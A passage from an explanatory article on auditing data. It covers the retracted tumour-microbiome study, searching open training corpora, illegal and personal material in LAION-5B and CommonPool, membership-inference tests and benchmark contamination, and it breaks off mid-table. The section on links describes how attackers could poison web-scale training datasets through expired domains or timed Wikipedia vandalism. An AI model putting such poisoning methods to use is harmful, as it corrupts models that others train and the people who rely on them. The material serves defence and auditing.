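The last two rows are the strongest evidence because both searches used the same reads and bacterial genomes and differed only in whether they included the human genome. The recreated *Streptococcus* count is higher than the original, probably because reads that could match several genera had only *Streptococcus* to match.

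The original study reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads across the bladder samples, while the re-analysis found 36. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) later extended the comparison to 25 cancer types and found that half of the original counts were at least 56 times too high.

The original team replied in February 2024 with *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues). They searched their database with Conterminator and found human sequence in 583 of 59,963 genomes, or about 1%, making up about 0.0006% of the bases. After they removed all 145 genera with an affected genome, the classifiers performed about as well as before. They also objected that the critics had switched to both a cleaner database and a human reference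 that did not exist in 2020 at the same time. With the critics' database, the newer reference alone cut the microbial counts by an average factor of about 25.

That objection is fair for the overall comparison of counts, but not for sample s2707, where the critics used reads filtered against the same old human reference as the original study and changed only the database. Adding a human genome to the database was also possible in 2020. If a better human reference removes most of the "microbial" reads, most of those reads were presumably human.

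The 1% figure also understates the problem. Ge and colleagues explain that the human DNA in bacterial entries usually comes from repeats, which are sequences that occur many times throughout the human genome. A bacterial entry that contains just one such repeat can match tens or even hundreds of thousands of human reads from a single sample. The true share of contaminated genomes was probably higher too. In a smaller database from the original study, a more sensitive search program by Sepich-Poore and colleagues found 229 contaminated genomes, while Conterminator had found 114.

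They had used that smaller database, with different software, to check their first results. To estimate its error rate, they simulated human reads and found that about 0.003% of them matched a microbe. TCGA's bladder cancer samples average 284 million reads, nearly all of them human, so this rate would produce about 8,400 false matches per sample. In the re-analysis, the 20 most abundant genera in those samples averaged between 10 and 447 reads each.

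### How zeros became labels

The second problem arose when Poore and colleagues normalised the counts. To recognise adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, one classifier relied most on *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses that infects shrimp and other crustaceans. In the raw table, only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from this genus, and that sample had two.

After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical samples had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A classifier could therefore find 90% of these cancers by selecting every sample at or below that value, and slightly under half of the selected samples would be adrenocortical. A classifier that combined several such genera could be much more accurate, even though none of them was present in the tumours.

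Gihawi and colleagues selected genera and samples for which every raw count was zero, so the raw counts contained nothing to distinguish one cancer from another. They then ran the original team's code on the normalised values for 66 of these genera in 12,803 tumours. The resulting classifiers had a median sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 90%, and they matched or beat the published classifiers for 14 of the 32 cancer types.

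The critics could not say exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong, but one likely cause is its adjustment for sequencing centre. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* that the data for ten cancer types came from a single centre, at the University of North Carolina, while another centre handled only four types. Adjusting for the centre can therefore add information about the cancer type to the data, even if nobody gives the software the diagnosis.

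Sepich-Poore and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory but doubt that it mattered. They trained classifiers separately on each centre's samples, so differences between centres could not affect the results. Classifiers trained on raw and normalised counts had similar accuracy and relied on similar genera. This is good evidence that the classifiers did not depend entirely on normalisation, but it does not show that the raw counts were correct.

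In *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (2025), Austin and Korem, who had also signed the 2024 reply, dispute the inference from the zeros. Their example is the centred log-ratio, a common calculation that divides each value by the geometric mean (a kind of average) of its sample and takes the logarithm. Zero has no logarithm, so analysts first add a tiny number, such as 0.000001, to every value.

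Suppose the geometric mean is typically 0.018 in one group of samples and 0.0009 in another, as in their simulation. A microbe that is absent from every sample then gets these values:

ln(0.000001 / 0.018) ≈ −9.8

ln(0.000001 / 0.0009) ≈ −6.8

The absent microbe now separates the two groups perfectly because its value depends on the rest of the sample, even though the calculation used no diagnosis and no other sample. Austin and Korem applied the same calculation to four genera that the critics had highlighted, and three of them, including *Hepandensovirus*, again had values linked to a cancer type.

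This shows that cancer-linked values in place of zeros do not prove that the diagnosis leaked into the data. But the centred log-ratio normally gives each sample its own value, so it does not easily explain why 71 tumours had the same number to nine decimal places. An adjustment for technical details that those samples shared seems more likely. Austin and Korem say they have not validated the original normalisation or its findings. If a transformed zero reflects the other counts in the sample, it reflects counts that consisted largely of human reads.

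The contaminated database and the missing human genome together put false microbial counts in the raw table, and correct normalisation would not have removed them. The normalisation error gave a shrimp virus an apparent link to cancer. A clean database would not have prevented this, because the virus's raw count was already zero. Only the database error is a case of contamination in a reference resource. The evidence for that error is also stronger, and the error is enough to undermine the claim that these microbes were in the tumours.

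### The retractions and what remains

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, after outside experts reviewed the criticisms and the reply. The notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, says that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. By then the paper had 610 citations.

More than a dozen other studies had used its data. One of them, from 2022, claimed to predict patients' survival and drug response from the microbes in their tumours. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) explain in *Retraction Note* that they withdrew the paper because they could not reproduce its results when they re-analysed their data with updated methods.

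A related study of fungi in tumours had a similar problem with its references. It reported 54,641 reads of the skin yeast *Malassezia globosa* in one sample, where Ge and colleagues found 4. Nearly all the matches fell on two short contigs in the yeast's genome that were human DNA. NCBI removed both in December 2023. Another fungus, *Trichosporon asahii*, seemed abundant in a different sample, but 99.99% of the matches fell within the same 80 bases, which contained a synthetic sequence used in preparing DNA for sequencing. Reads from an organism that is present should be spread across its genome, so checking where the matches fall is a simple test for this kind of error. According to *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, the researchers behind the fungal study maintain that they have adequately addressed the criticisms of the earlier methods.

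The best argument for the original team is that cancers remain distinguishable after stricter filtering. Sepich-Poore and colleagues applied the critics' procedure to the whole TCGA collection and trained a new classifier on 24 cancer types. Given one tumour from each of two types, it could distinguish them correctly about 97% of the time on average. The data therefore differ between cancers, but the difference need not come from microbes that lived in the tumours. Ge and colleagues found mostly common skin, mouth and gut bacteria, in normal samples as well as tumours, and suspect that many came from the people and laboratories that handled the tissue. Hospitals also supplied different mixes of cancers, so a classifier might partly rely on signs of where a sample came from. Training on one sequencing centre at a time does not rule this out if the centre received tissue from several hospitals.

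Other data also contradict the original counts. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* checked two methods of counting bacteria in TCGA's mouth tumours against an earlier study that had sequenced a bacterial gene directly. The correlation with that study's results was −0.03 for Poore's method and 0.73 for another program. *Microbiome analysis of 940 lung cancers in never-smokers* filtered its reads against the complete human genome and found no clinically relevant associations with microbes.

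These re-analyses do not show that tumours are sterile. Ge and colleagues report more than 1,000 HPV reads in 50 of 64 cervical tumours, but in only one of the 66 other samples from cervical cancer patients. TCGA had already identified these reads by comparing the samples with known HPV genomes, so the counts do not test Ge and colleagues' stricter method. They do show that tumour sequencing can detect a microbe where there is good reason to expect one. *The new microbiome on the block* argues that decades of experiments support the presence of microbes in at least a few tumour types.

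### Public reads, saved tables and a dated database

The critics could settle so much because they had access to the data and code. They could retest sample s2707 using TCGA's reads, which were available from the US National Cancer Institute. Poore and colleagues had published their code and their tables from before and after normalisation, so anyone could see what a zero in the first table became in the second. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer praised this openness. They also listed a checksum for each file they used, a short string that changes if the file does, so that others can confirm they have the same version.

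The third was the date of the database. The original team considered the database, at more than 1.3 terabytes, too large to post online. But they had described how they built it and when they downloaded the bacterial genomes, and GenBank keeps old entries, so the critics could reassemble the relevant part. Sepich-Poore and colleagues fairly complain that the critics never examined the actual database, though only the original team had a copy to search.

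Such details were missing or wrong in the fungal study, which reported 101,344 reads of the yeast *Candida albicans* in one tumour sample. When Ge and colleagues followed the published filtering steps, only 93,556 reads from all organisms remained, of which 230 matched the yeast. They think the yeast was in the sample but could not work out how the original study had arrived at its count.

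## Searching the shared corpora that models learn from

The critics of the cancer study could go back to the original reads. The closest equivalent for an AI model is its training corpus, and several large corpora are public. An auditor with a copy can search for a suspect sentence or image instead of inferring its presence from the model's behaviour. The main difficulty, as with GenBank, is the size of the corpora.

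### Indexing trillions of words

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Without an index, a search program would have to reread the whole corpus for every new phrase. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that avoids this by doing the slow work of sorting once, in advance.

Take the text "the cat saw the dog". There are five places to start reading, which give five strings. In alphabetical order they are:

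1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

The two strings that begin with "the" are now next to each other. In a text of any length, all occurrences of a phrase form one block in the sorted list, so the program only has to find where the block starts and ends. It checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. For a trillion tokens this takes about 40 steps.

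The list stores only the starting positions, at five bytes each, and the text itself takes two bytes per token. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index took up about 10 terabytes, and one machine built it in two days. Counting a phrase of any length took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu's team indexed four open corpora totaling five trillion tokens and put a search page online. Infini-gram sorts every position in the text, whereas Conterminator sorted only a sample of words from each sequence.

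*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index to match a model's answers to its training data. It covers the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all the training data. The largest model's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. Many of these are everyday phrases, so it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch. For 98 test conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, this took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

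### What open corpora contain

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, examined ten corpora that developers had used to train language and image models. To find duplicates, they computed a hash, a kind of checksum, for each document and looked for repeated hashes. About half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates, as were about half the captions in LAION-2B-en, a collection of English image captions. The share was over 60% in another corpus, the Pile, but its makers had repeated some sources on purpose. An auditor can't tell from the hashes whether duplication was deliberate, and needs the makers' notes to find out.

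Simple counts can also reveal documents that nobody thought to search for. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long, and these came from a set of mathematics problems cut to that length. The corpus C4 contained no exact duplicates, because its makers had removed them. But it still had clusters of documents of identical length, including pages from a phone-lookup site that differed only in the phone number.

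Searches for personal details were less reliable. Elazar and colleagues used patterns to find email addresses and phone numbers, then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. In eight of the ten corpora, at least 92% of the email matches were correct. But in LAION-2B-en, only 7 of the 100 phone number matches were real, so an uncorrected count would have been about 14 times too high.

Whether a document belongs in a corpus also depends on what the corpus is for. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Common Crawl leaves hate speech in its archive because some researchers study it. Pages containing it may be unwanted in a corpus for training a chatbot.

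### Copied questions and reworded ones

Elazar and colleagues also searched four of the corpora for the test questions of 82 benchmarks. They counted a question as contaminated if every part of its input appeared in a single document. For 15 benchmarks, at least 5% of the questions were in one or more of the corpora. RedPajama contained over half the questions from eight of these benchmarks, and every question from COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. The researchers reported that the other 67 benchmarks did not appear.

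They describe their figures as an upper bound on exact copying. A long document might contain all the parts of a short question by chance, and the search did not require it to contain the correct answer too. But total contamination could still be higher than the figures, because the search could not find reworded questions.

A more flexible test looks for shared sequences of *n* words, called *n*-grams. A question of *L* words contains *L* − *n* + 1 of them. For example, "Which gas do plants take in from the air when they make sugar?" has 13 words and therefore nine five-word sequences. Suppose a corpus contains one of these versions, together with the answer:

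| Text in the corpus | Five-word sequences shared |
|---|---|
| Which gas do plants take in from the air when they make sugar? | 9 of 9 |
| Which gas do plants take in from the atmosphere when they make sugar? | 4 of 9 |
| To make sugar, plants absorb a gas from the air. Name it. | 0 of 9 |
| Quel gaz les plantes absorbent-elles pour fabriquer du sucre ? | 0 of 9 |

Any of the four could teach a model the answer, but the test catches only the first two. Shorter sequences do not help much, because the one three-word sequence that the paraphrase shares with the question, "from the air", also appears in a great many uncontaminated pages. Longer sequences cause fewer false alarms but miss more contamination. This question contains only one 13-word sequence, so changing a single word prevents a match at that length.

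There is also no settled rule for what to count as contamination. Before testing infini-gram, Liu and colleagues removed training documents that overlapped too much with their test texts. They point out that an identical sentence might be contamination or a quotation that would also appear when a model is in ordinary use.

Code can be paraphrased by renaming its variables, which doesn't change what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code altered in this way. OLMoTrace did better than another method, HST, on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than HST on a measure that rewards ranking the true source first. Longer snippets contained more renamed variables, which broke them into short pieces that also appeared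 in many other files.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Images need a different kind of search. LAION-5B is a table of about 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions, that the German non-profit LAION compiled from Common Crawl. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material.

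Child-protection organisations keep hashes of known illegal images, so the researchers could check for these images without viewing them. Thiel used cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files, and perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which are designed to match even after small changes to the image. He also used image classifiers and looked for images similar to those already found.

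The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined over 32 million entries, about 0.6% of the dataset, focusing on those that LAION's software had tagged as "unsafe". 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The researchers called the confirmed number "a significant undercount", which is plausible given how much of the dataset they left unexamined. Fortune (2023) reports that they scanned no other dataset, so similar images may be in other public collections.

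LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. LAION (2024) explains that two child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with hashes of the images in its dataset and found 2,236 links to remove, including all 1,008 that the Stanford study had confirmed.

LAION could do this because it had computed hashes of its images in early 2023 to guard against tampering. It estimates that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were already dead, so without the hashes nobody could have checked which images they had pointed to.

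LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to material its partners knew about, which seems too strong because the comparison required exact hash matches, and a resized copy of a known image has a different hash. Only 1,714 of the matches came from Thiel's 3,114 hashes, possibly because some websites altered their images between LAION's download and his. The comparison also could not detect illegal images that no one had listed. LAION partly compensated by removing about 65 million more entries that had both a very high "unsafe" score and suspicious words in the text.

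People who hold older copies or derived datasets can also compare their links with the cleaned table, Re-LAION-5B, and delete any that are missing from it. The vast majority of the deleted links are harmless, so the comparison does not reveal which ones led to illegal images.

### Personal documents in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, is an even larger table of the same kind, with 12.8 billion images and captions. Its makers warned that it very probably contained sensitive data, and tried to limit this by having the download program blur faces. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) checked how much personal information remained.

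The researchers took a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries. To find résumés, they used software to read the text inside the images and searched it for words such as "curriculum vitae". They found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. They inspected these by hand and kept the 805 that were legible and not obviously fake. They then looked for the people named and kept the 168 résumés with at least three details that matched a public profile or news report.

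Each image in the sample represents about a thousand in the full dataset, which suggests that the full set contains 168,000 résumés. Allowing for chance, Hong and colleagues estimate between 136,000 and 200,000. The true number is probably higher, since many real people have no public profile to match against a résumé. The sample also contained passports, driving licences and credit cards with their security codes.

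The blurring software often failed. In one group of 139 images that showed faces, it missed the faces in 20. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million faces in the whole dataset.

A small sample is enough to estimate something this common, but it can easily miss rare material. A random 0.1% of LAION-5B would contain about two of the 2,236 links that LAION removed, and about one in nine such samples would contain none. If someone had planted 100 images in the dataset, a sample of that size would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. An auditor looking for rare contamination needs to search the whole collection.

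### Why a list of links is not a record

LAION-5B and CommonPool contain links instead of images because storing and distributing billions of images would be expensive and legally risky. Users have to download the images themselves and may not get the same ones the datasets' makers saw. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, though all of them had worked in March 2023.

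A link that still works may also lead to different content than it once did. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared images from the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset that were downloaded in 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Most changes of this kind are harmless, such as a website compressing its pictures.

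Web domains expire, and anyone can then buy them. A buyer can put any image at the old address, and people who download the dataset will pair it with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset. Another dataset, COYO-700M, already included expired domains on the day of its release because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

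The team bought some of the expired domains and recorded the requests to see whether people still downloaded the old datasets. The domains returned only error messages. Over six months, more than 800 downloads passed through domains that an attacker could have owned.

They also looked for signs of past attacks of this kind by checking for changed images on domains that had changed hands. Among the larger domains in Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one case, a reseller who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million of 408 million images had changed within nine months. They checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This makes a large, crude attack unlikely, but a careful attacker who changed a few images on an obscure domain could have escaped notice.

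Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, so that download programs could reject any image that had changed. Six datasets adopted this, including LAION's. The hashes only help if download programs check them, and most of the programs for two older face datasets didn't. Strict checking also discards images with harmless changes, and would have left only a third of Conceptual Captions 3M. Perceptual hashes would keep more of the images, but an attacker can design an image that passes the check.

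An auditor also needs to know when the hashes were computed. LAION's hashes date from early 2023, so they cannot show what a developer downloaded in 2022. Only the developer could show that, if it kept the images or recorded their hashes at the time.

Stored copies have a different weakness, which is that they can keep vandalism even if editors undo it at the source minutes later. Many corpora include the snapshots that Wikipedia regularly publishes of all its articles. Carlini and colleagues showed that a vandal could predict when the snapshot program would reach a given article and edit it just beforehand. They estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. An auditor could at least find the damage later, because the snapshot preserves the altered text and Wikipedia's edit history records when each change was made.

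### Closed corpora and unknown effects

Outsiders cannot search the training corpora of most leading models. In 2024 LAION listed GPT, Claude and Gemini among the models whose developers do not disclose their training data. The list also included Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download.

Even when a dataset is public, outsiders often cannot tell who trained on it or which parts they used. People had downloaded CommonPool and its subsets 2.2 million times, but Hong and colleagues could not determine whether any popular commercial model had used them. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, told The Register that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, but it would not say whether it had known about the illegal images.

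Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" a "digital fossil". Because GPT-3's training data is not public, they could only infer when and how the phrase got into it. Searching the data could provide more direct evidence. The phrase is well suited to such a search because almost nobody would write it on purpose. The surrounding text would show whether each copy came from a badly scanned 1950s paper or a mistranslation from Farsi.

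Finding the phrase in Common Crawl itself would be weaker evidence, since OpenAI could have filtered out those pages before training. The phrase is also a less useful marker in newer corpora, which may include the many articles about the mistake. A recent model might produce the phrase because it was trained on those articles.

A match in the right corpus still does not show that the document affected the model. Liu and colleagues warn OLMoTrace users not to treat the documents it finds as the cause of an answer. In one of their examples, an OLMo model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one step of the solution word for word in the training data. That step, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, could appear in any textbook on the subject, so the match is not evidence that the model had seen the problem.

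The Stanford researchers were similarly cautious about LAION-5B. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, they say that a model can combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children, so it might produce abusive images even if its training data contained none. They thought the illegal images probably also had some influence, particularly those that occurred repeatedly, but a search of the dataset could not measure that influence.

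Some methods estimate how much each training document influenced a given output. Liu and colleagues say that the classical method, influence functions, needs too much computation to use on trillions of tokens. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspect documents and compare the two versions, but this requires the full corpus and the money for a second training run.

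## Inferring training data from a model's behaviour

When a developer keeps its training corpus closed, outsiders can examine only the model. A model usually predicts text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it wasn't. Membership inference uses this difference to judge whether a given item was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it can work on classifiers, including some built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, even if the investigator sees only their predictions. Membership inference is harder on language models because they are trained on far more data, and typically on most of it only about once.

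The tests an auditor can run depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor sees only the text the model writes. Grey-box access adds the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and white-box access adds the weights. Most of the tests below need at least grey-box access, which many commercial services do not offer.

### Loss and the likelihood ratio

As a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, so it is low when the model predicted the text well. Suppose the four tokens of a short sentence had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is

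(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15.

Training changes the weights to reduce the loss on the training text, so a low loss on a text is some evidence that the model was trained on it. But simple, conventional writing also has a low loss, even when it wasn't in the training data. One correction subtracts the loss of a reference model that was not trained on the text. Another divides the loss by the text's compressed size, because predictable text compresses well. The Min-K% test uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

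A more thorough correction uses a likelihood ratio. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, sometimes with the text and sometimes without it, and recording the loss on that text each time. The ratio is

(how likely the observed loss is with the text) / (how likely it is without the text).

Suppose the losses average 2.0 for models trained with the text and 2.1 for models trained without it, and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. An observed loss of 1.95 is then about 2.7 times as likely if the text was in the training data. An auditor who began with even odds would now be about 73% sure that it was. But training all those models takes a lot of compute.

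### Testing one document at a time

Researchers usually report how well such tests work as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. They took seen texts from the Pile's training portion and unseen texts from its held-out portion. For the largest model (12 billion parameters), the five AUCs on the Pile as a whole were between 0.51 and 0.56. Only computer code gave results above 0.6.

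Duan and colleagues suggest that a single pass through a huge corpus leaves little trace of any one document in the model. Unseen texts also usually overlap with the training data. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared there. When they kept only unseen articles with little overlap, the AUC of the plain loss test rose from 0.52 to 0.67.

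Replacing a single random token in a training text was also enough to make the tests classify it as unseen. Searching a corpus for exact matches has a similar weakness, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, reports that Min-K% also does worse on paraphrases. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had earlier found that tests often made the opposite error, flagging unseen items that closely resembled training items. Both errors matter to an auditor who has to say which item was in the data.

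Better tests might have found more. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) therefore used the likelihood ratio, despite the computation it requires. They trained over 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters each, on random halves of large samples of web text. With a typical amount of data and a single pass through it, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.55 for the largest model. Ten passes raised the AUC to 0.80 for one of the smaller models.

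In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 documents that the test ranked as most likely to be in the training data were in it. Guessing would have found about 500. None of the 713 was practical to extract. Even the easiest would take about 230,000 prompts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens word for word. A model's failure to reproduce a document is therefore poor evidence that the document was absent from its training data.

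Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to an ideal experiment. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. The institute's own run served as the control, because it used the same data in the same order apart from the inserted documents.

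With the twin as the reference model, the AUC for new documents inserted once was 0.767. But with one threshold for all document types and a false positive rate of 1%, the basic test found only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If an auditor used it on 10,000 documents, 100 of which had been in the training data, it would flag about 4 documents correctly and 99 wrongly. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source found 31.4%. Tests without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance.

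Repetition made detection much easier. The test found most of the inserted scientific papers at a 1% false positive rate once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. The effect of documents inserted early in the stage faded to at most 21% of its peak by the end. Later training to follow instructions weakened the effect less, leaving 89% of it on average.

The experiment also exposed a source of false alarms. The new model got better at predicting scientific papers that neither training run had included, because it had trained on similar papers. This improvement was larger than the extra effect of training on a particular paper. Anyone who compared the two models without matched controls could have wrongly concluded that the new model had trained on these papers.

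### Telling seen from unseen without a model

Many earlier studies had reported much better results, with AUCs of about 0.8. They often compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts written later. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, asked how well a program could separate the two groups if it never consulted the model. On all eight collections they examined, their simple programs did better than the best published test. The table gives the share of seen texts found in four of the collections:

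| Collection | False positive rate | Best published test | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier dates against one month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

WikiMIA's seen articles date from before 2017 and its unseen ones from after the start of 2023. Just checking each text for dates from 2023 onwards identified 52.3% of the seen articles, and a program that counted words did better. For the papers in the second row, Das and colleagues looked at the years of the works each paper cited. Even a one-month gap left clues. Papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a particular conference's label as papers from February.

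The evaluations of the published tests cannot rule out that the tests relied on such clues, though this does not prove that they did. Duan and colleagues found direct evidence that dates matter. When they replaced their unseen Wikipedia articles with ones written in or after August 2023, the best AUC for the same model, the largest Pythia, rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The tumour classifiers may have had a similar problem if they recognised hospitals instead of microbes.

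*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general objection that an auditor cannot fairly accuse a developer without knowing how often the test would flag a text if the model had not trained on it. The proper negative control is the same model trained without that text. For a large commercial model, outsiders do not know the rest of the training data and could not afford to repeat the training, so they have no sound way to measure the false positive rate.

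Zhang and colleagues consider several substitutes. Das and colleagues showed that later texts differ in date and subject. Texts from just before and after the cutoff are more alike, but the stated cutoff may be wrong, or the developer may have collected that source much earlier. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a guide to ways a benchmark can leak, also treats a comparison around the cutoff date as evidence but not proof.

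Another substitute is an author's unpublished drafts, which the developer could not have had. But publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model may have trained on their writing. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles all use the name.

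The objection is convincing for closed models. A good control is possible when a developer has published its full training recipe. Banaei and colleagues got 92% of the twin's advantage over chance from another official run that used the same data in a different order. But an auditor who has the data needed to repeat the training can search it directly for the document.

### Random markers and verbatim copies

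Zhang and colleagues propose a test that avoids the problem by making the text random. Suppose a news site picks a nine-digit number at random for each article, hides it in the page's code and keeps a record. An auditor later measures a model's loss on the real number and on 999 other numbers picked the same way. If the model's training had nothing to do with the real number, that number is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the chance that it has the lowest loss is 1 in 1,000.

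If there are *N* possible markers, the chance that the real one ranks among the top *k* by accident is at most *k*/*N*. The auditor knows this limit on the false positive rate without training another model, because the randomness comes from the publisher's choice of marker. That choice must be truly random, and the marker must be too meaningless to influence what other people write.

A watermark works similarly. The publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and slightly favours green ones when generating the text. A model trained on the text may then favour them too. Zhang and colleagues describe a passage with 28 green tokens, where about 9 would be normal. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They say such a signal can be detectable even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

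Both methods require someone to act before the developer collects the data, so they are of little use for most old contamination. They can help only if a document already contains a random string and someone knows how the string was chosen.

Verbatim extraction can work on ordinary documents. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, distinctive passage word for word, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues mention common rules of thumb, such as requiring at least 50 tokens of unpredictable text that the prompt did not supply. The model could still have learned the passage from a quotation elsewhere. That matters in a copyright dispute over one particular copy, but much less when checking whether a test answer was anywhere in the training data.

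OpenAI relied partly on this kind of evidence in 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real bugs in open-source software. The original fixes are public. OpenAI said that the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. It also found that some of the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions. The reproduced fixes are strong evidence that those tasks were in the training data, but they do not show how much contamination raised the models' scores.

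### The order of the questions

If the order of a benchmark's questions is arbitrary, that order is a source of randomness. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) used this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* to test whether a model had been trained on a whole benchmark. Despite the paper's title, the test requires grey-box access because it uses token probabilities.

Benchmark makers usually publish the questions as a file, in a fixed order. A model that trained on the file may have learned this order, and will then give it a higher probability than a shuffled one. If the order is arbitrary, a model that did not train on the file should not systematically favour it over any other.

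The auditor joins the questions into one long text, computes its probability, and repeats this for *m* random shuffles. If *b* of the shuffles are more probable than the published order, the p-value is

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

With 99 shuffles, there are 100 orders including the published one. For an uncontaminated model, the published order is equally likely to take any rank, so it comes first with probability 1/100. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.01, however well the model has memorised the file. A p-value of one in a million would require 999,999 shuffles, and the model would have to process the entire benchmark for each one.

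Oren and colleagues reduced the computation needed by splitting the benchmark into about 50 groups of neighbouring questions. For each group, they subtracted the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. Without contamination, these differences should average zero, and they used a standard t-test to check this. If 50 groups had an average difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, *t* would be 1 / (2/√50), about 3.5, and the p-value would be below 0.001. This version can give very small p-values with few shuffles because it combines many small differences.

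To check the test, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, which they had first shuffled to make the order arbitrary. Results for five of them show how much repetition matters:

| Benchmark | Copies in training data | *p*, whole benchmark | *p*, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
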